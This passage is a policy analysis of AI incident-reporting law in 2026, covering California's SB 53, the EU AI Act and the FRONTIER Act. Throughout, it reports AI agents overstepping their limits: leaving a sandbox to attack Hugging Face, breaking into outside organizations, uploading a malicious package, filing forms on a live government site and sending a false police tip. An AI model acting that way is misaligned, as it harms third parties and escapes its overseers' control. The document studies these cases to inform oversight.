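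California treated these cases the same way. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the German website or the additional incidents at other companies. California therefore would not have learned of the two incidents through a state report, and outsiders revealed the RubyGems allegations.

### Break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between July 30 and September 9, all during cybersecurity tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic judged this behavior reckless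 and misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

The configuration error does not break the causal link under a but-for test, because the attacks also would not have happened without the models. A contribution test gives the same result. The error might matter in a lawsuit, where a court may have to divide responsibility between a model's developer and whoever set up the test. It matters less for a report, which can describe both causes.

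As in the Hugging Face case, California's first three categories do not apply because no one has reported an injury or losses anywhere near $1 billion. The deception category is more clearly inapplicable, since a model that attacks a real company by mistake, without hiding it from its developer, has not used deceptive techniques against that developer. The category therefore distinguishes between two fairly similar break-ins by what the models did to their developers' records rather than to their victims.

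Whether the AI Act required a report depends largely on which models were already on the EU market and what damage they did. Unauthorized access alone is not one of the four harms. The Code's cybersecurity category might cover it on the wider reading, again with a five-day deadline. Anthropic would find it harder to invoke the testing exemption for a model it had already released in Europe, because the exemption covers activity before release.

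In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where it could do harm only after someone else downloaded and ran it. If a hospital's programmer had unknowingly installed it and the hospital had lost its patient records, the EU's word "indirectly" would plainly have covered the harm despite the programmer's role. "Materially contribute" should have covered it too, because the package did the damage, but SB 53 would still have required mass casualties or more than $1 billion in losses.

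The Commission official's statement on July 31 shows that Anthropic told the Commission about its earliest incidents before publishing them, but not that it filed a serious incident report or accepted that it had a duty to file one. A company can notify regulators early simply so that they don't learn the news from a journalist.

A disclosure in October described a model that had filed visa forms on a live US government website. This case seems closer than the break-ins to the indirect harms in the Commission's examples. If a form contained a real traveler's details, a consular officer might rely on it and refuse that person a visa. Under the EU standard, the filing would still be an indirect cause of the refusal, even though the officer made the decision. But refusing an American visa does not in itself infringe an EU obligation, so the provider would have to report the incident only if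 the filing also caused a listed harm, such as a breach of EU data protection law. None of California's four categories would cover a mistaken form unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

### How officials obtained information without a reporting duty

The Commission asked questions about the break-ins without first having to decide whether any of them was a serious incident. On July 31, senior officials responded to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Two days later, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. These include orders to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

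MLex reports that by early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies and was working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the questions in October. They covered external evaluation, how companies monitor their models' use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

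According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about the number and effects of their incidents, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission would have had little need to ask for the number if earlier notices had fully covered all the incidents. This does not prove that either company missed a mandatory report, since many of the incidents may have fallen below the reporting threshold.

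By early December, the Commission had announced no finding against either company. It could fine them for refusing to answer an information request or for inadequate security without interpreting "directly or indirectly".

California also used other powers. Mission Local reported in September that Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the state sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court may therefore have to consider whether OpenAI's choices caused the attack and whether the company could have foreseen it. It would have to interpret "materially contribute" only if the state also relied on SB 53's definitions.

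Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to judge when reporting thresholds are so high, because a lack of reports could mean either that companies are hiding incidents or that nothing reportable has happened. The break-ins had already prompted calls to lower the thresholds, with Arnold and Llerena among the first to make them.

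### Why the causal words remain largely untested

In the seven incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, not counting the visa forms, the models took the actions at issue. None involved a criminal who asked a chatbot for help he could have got elsewhere, which is the kind of case where a but-for test and a contribution test are most likely to give different results. The nearest equivalent in the summer's events is the doubt about what Sol added to the unreleased model, and it matters only if the testing exemption covers one model but not the other.

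Seven incidents are also too few to show that cases of replaceable help are rare. Suppose such cases made up 35% of all AI incidents. A random sample of seven would still contain none of them about 5% of the time:

0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05

The absence of such cases is therefore only weak evidence, even against the possibility that they make up a fairly large share. These incidents are also far from a random sample, because they came to light when companies examined their own tests or outsiders noticed unexplained activity. The developer holds most of the records when a model attacks somebody during a test, but when a criminal uses a chatbot, the developer may see a conversation that looks harmless, while the evidence of the attack is on the criminal's computer.

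According to Mission Local, METR's investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI restricted them to the period from June 26 to July 13. Their report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of how far OpenAI's own decisions contributed. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the developer's contribution as well as the model's, so this gap in the evidence could matter in a case with greater harm.

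The incidents give fairly good evidence about the harm thresholds. An attack on a real company by hundreds of AI agents, without human direction, fell short of all three of California's harm-based categories and probably of Article 3(49). A looser causal standard would not have changed the California result, because nobody seriously doubted that the AI had caused the attack. Testing the causal wording would require a case such as a fatal hospital attack in which police recovered both the attacker's chat log and evidence of his other sources of help. To test California's wording, that case would also have to involve many more victims and a kind of AI conduct on the state's list.

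## August to December 2026: Proposals to change what must be reported

After the summer's break-ins, companies, researchers and officials proposed new reporting rules. Most would lower the harm threshold or extend reporting to events that harmed nobody, and almost none would change the words "materially contribute" or "directly or indirectly". Broader reporting is a reasonable response to the Hugging Face break-in, which fell short of California's harm threshold, but it would not settle what a developer must do when a criminal uses its chatbot for help he could have found elsewhere.

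### Asking who directed the agent

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

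On October 15, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system through which developers would report breaches, hacks and other problems. The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that comes closest to proposing a new causal standard. It defines a "control incident" as an incident in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

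The Hugging Face break-in would be a control incident, because nobody had directed the agents to leave their sandbox or attack another company. The hospital attack would not be one, because the attacker directed the chatbot. This test is much easier to apply than a but-for test, because a developer can often see in its logs who asked for an action but can't see there what an attacker would have done without the model.

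The drawback is that the definition excludes every crime in which a person directs the model, including the nerve agent attack. Michael's system might cover some of these crimes, because Stan reports that it should also warn of jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. The Claude break-ins are harder to classify because the models were partly following Anthropic's instructions to attack what the company believed were simulated targets. The break-ins may still qualify, because the definition includes actions that compromise an operator's implicit limits on a task.

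Neither the guidance nor the task force's demand seems to have created an enforceable reporting duty. Stan reports that participants in the October 15 meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the task force and AI companies set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists dates for auditors, control standards and board reviews, but none for the reporting system.

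### OpenAI's proposed threshold

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and put that party's confidential data at risk. This threshold is far below California's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

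The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition. The agents got past the company's security, and the word "could" means that it would not matter whether they took any confidential data. However, Constantin describes a duty to monitor, so to make the break-in reportable, legislators would also have to add such incidents to the events that developers must report.

Extending SB 53 to models in training would not by itself have made the break-in reportable. The law's reporting categories do not exclude models in testing, except for deception that a test is designed to provoke. California's officials said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. They did not say it happened too early in the model's development.

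OpenAI's definition is also narrow, because it requires a risk to both security controls and confidential information. It would not cover an agent that breaks into a water company's network and stops the pumps but could never have reached a confidential file, or a model that deceives only its own developer. A narrow definition limits the number of reports, but this one closely matches an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed.

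No such amendment seems to have become law. OpenAI made its request ten days before the California legislature's deadline for passing most bills in its 2025–26 session. The next session begins on December 7, 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would remove the harm requirement from two of California's four incident categories. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" of the model, even if nobody was hurt. The other two categories, catastrophes and deception of the developer, would stay almost the same.

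OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control within 72 hours of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. A theft of model weights that injures nobody, which California's law does not cover, would also become reportable.

The bill does not define "loss of control". The term could cover only agents that escape or resist their developer's commands, or it could also include an agent that deletes one file after its user has told it to stop. This uncertainty could be expensive, because a developer could owe up to $1 million for each day that a violation continues. A report 30 days late could cost $30 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

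The federal bill keeps "materially contribute" without defining it, but adds cyber weapons to the weapons covered and replaces California's requirement of expert-level help with "assistance that is not publicly available". California's law would exclude the hospital attack even if it had killed 60 people, but the federal bill might cover it because the chatbot repaired the attack code. The developer would then have to decide whether that repair materially contributed to the deaths, a question that would arise in more cases under the bill than under California's law.

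The new wording also creates a problem because the exclusion for public information still disregards what other foundation models can provide, but the phrase "not publicly available" has no such qualification. If a free rival chatbot could have repaired the code equally well, the developer could argue that the assistance was publicly available, which would bring back part of the but-for test for this kind of help. The Attorney General could reply that the drafters, having disregarded rival models in one clause, would not have meant them to excuse developers in another.

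### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would override state rules on incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk for frontier AI. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules on how people use AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

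The bill's supporters want one national standard. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor quoted by Representative Obernolte's office, contrasts the bill with a patchwork of state rules. That argument is fairly weak for incident definitions, because the three states already use the same four categories. It is stronger for deadlines, because California allows 15 days and the other two allow 72 hours.

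For incident reports, preemption would replace the state definitions with a broader federal one, but it would also prevent states from going further, for instance by requiring reports of near misses. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set up the reporting system, so if preemption began at once, developers might have nowhere to send a mandatory report for six months. The sponsors' summary does not give a start date for preemption.

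SB 53 already has a milder way to avoid duplicate reports. Under the text on Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then comply with the state's reporting rules by following the federal ones. This would give companies a single process and leave the state free to require more.

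LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the bill does not seem to have passed the House since. Unless enacted first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Reporting near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on September 18, goes further than the FRONTIER Act. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses in the EU and the US states. It also recommends requiring reports of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In Europe, that change would end the dispute over whether the AI Act's testing exemption covered the Hugging Face break-in.

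A but-for test depends on whether the harm would still have happened without the AI, while a near-miss rule depends on whether the AI would have led to harm if nothing had prevented it. For example, when the dispatcher noticed that the AI had ranked a heart attack too low, a near-miss rule would depend on what would have happened if she had missed the error. EU negotiators gave up this kind of rule when they deleted "might have led" from the AI Act.

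Whether a near-miss rule would have covered the break-in depends on the rule's wording and its harm threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. The federal guidance requires a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, according to Hoefer. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the intrusion would spread through models that other companies download and do $1 billion of damage. This is a near miss if any possibility counts, but probably not if the catastrophe had to be imminent. The case for reporting it is much stronger under the AI Act's threshold, because serious damage to one company's property would be enough.

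GovAI's other recommendations cover what happens after a report: independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own. The brief also notes that the EU does not require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

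*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), is more cautious. It treats SB 53 as a first step, names how to sort incident information as one of California's important early choices, and says the state must ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. That goal supports a wider trigger, but it does not settle whether an event like the Hugging Face break-in is serious enough to report. The Office of Emergency Services could improve its forms and sorting on its own, but only legislators can lower the statutory threshold.

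| Proposal | Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable? | Deciding words | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House demand | Yes | "Incidents" involving a developer's models | Reporting system still in preparation |
| Federal guidance | Yes, but reporting is voluntary | "Uninstructed actions" | Published October 16 |
| OpenAI's amendment | Yes, if legislators add a reporting duty | "Could bypass a third party's security controls" | Not enacted |
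| FRONTIER Act | Yes | "Loss of control" | Not enacted, lapses on January 3 |
| GovAI's brief | Probably in the EU, less certain in California | "Near misses" | Recommendation |
| Carnegie report | Unclear | "Serious incidents" | Recommendation |

### Too many reports, and too few

Wider reporting triggers could produce more reports than an agency can handle. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and an agent seriously exceeds its instructions in one task per million. If each case counted as a loss of control, the company would have to send 10 reports a day, or 3,650 a year. The agency could easily miss a dangerous escape among thousands of reports about less dangerous events.

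Medical device reporting shows that this concern is realistic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million device reports a year. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and also malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again, so the rules cover many near misses. The rules also avoid much of the argument about causation, because a device counts as having contributed if it "may have been" a factor. None of the autumn's main AI proposals would adopt that wording, although it would spare developers from working out what an attacker could have done alone.

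Yet most events can go unreported even when many reports are filed. In 1986, Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. More serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries themselves. The FDA still warns that nobody can use its reports alone to calculate how often a device fails, because it does not know how many failures go unreported.

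One solution is to require full reports only of the worst events and periodic summaries of the rest. The FDA now accepts quarterly summaries of some familiar malfunctions. Kaiser Health News found in 2019 that, under an earlier version of this approach, manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to a database that doctors and patients could not see. The FDA closed that program and released the data. For AI, a sensible division would be an immediate report when an agent enters another organization's systems or disables its developer's monitoring, and a quarterly count of smaller failures. Far fewer companies would have to report than in the device industry, since the FRONTIER Act covers only those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

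The best-known argument for reporting near misses comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings across the industry, and it now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

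Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the following decades, but near-miss reports were only one possible reason. After the same crash, regulators also required cockpit alarms that warn of approaching ground, and pilot training and air traffic control improved. The TWA crash is better evidence that sharing warnings helps than the later accident figures are of how much it helps. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure may similarly have led Anthropic and Meta to look for break-ins by their own models, though they might have found them anyway. According to Constantin, both companies disclosed such break-ins within days of the news about Hugging Face.

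### Reports as evidence in court

A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers might therefore recommend a vague report, or argue that the event was not reportable. Lowering the reporting threshold would give them more such arguments.

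Aviation reduces this incentive by having pilots report to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes do not qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to consider, among other things, how reporting differs between regulators and non-regulatory agencies.

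GovAI recommends trying out safe harbors, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly. On November 12, the White House's task force also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage reports (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A month earlier, it had threatened unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report. But federal agencies cannot promise immunity from state or private lawsuits. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack four days after the meeting.

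The FRONTIER Act would restrict access to reports within the government to staff who need them. Its reporting section does not forbid lawyers from using a report in court if they obtain one. A better compromise might keep the report itself out of court but let victims prove the same facts from emails, logs and testimony. Companies could then report candidly without escaping responsibility for the harm.

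Employees are another source of information when a company stays silent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially. But its reporting section does not protect employees from being fired for doing so, which is the more serious omission.

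### Understanding and detecting incidents

An agency also needs to understand the reports it receives. The FRONTIER Act requires a report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and anything the Commerce Department adds by regulation. Such a report would have shown little about the Hugging Face break-in. Even METR's on-site investigation did not cover the company's safeguards.

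Independent investigations would help, but an agency has the resources for only a few, and it would need technical staff to decide which reports to investigate. California has begun to hire such staff. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. The federal guidance also recommends tamper-resistant logs and a root-cause analysis of each incident, so developers that follow it would have better evidence to give investigators.

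Even a broad rule depends on developers noticing what their models do. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have started running only when Anthropic learned of the tip, so the two months before that would not have counted. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty addresses this delay more directly than any change to the reporting trigger. But its definition would not cover the false tip, because the model did not have to bypass anyone's security to send it.
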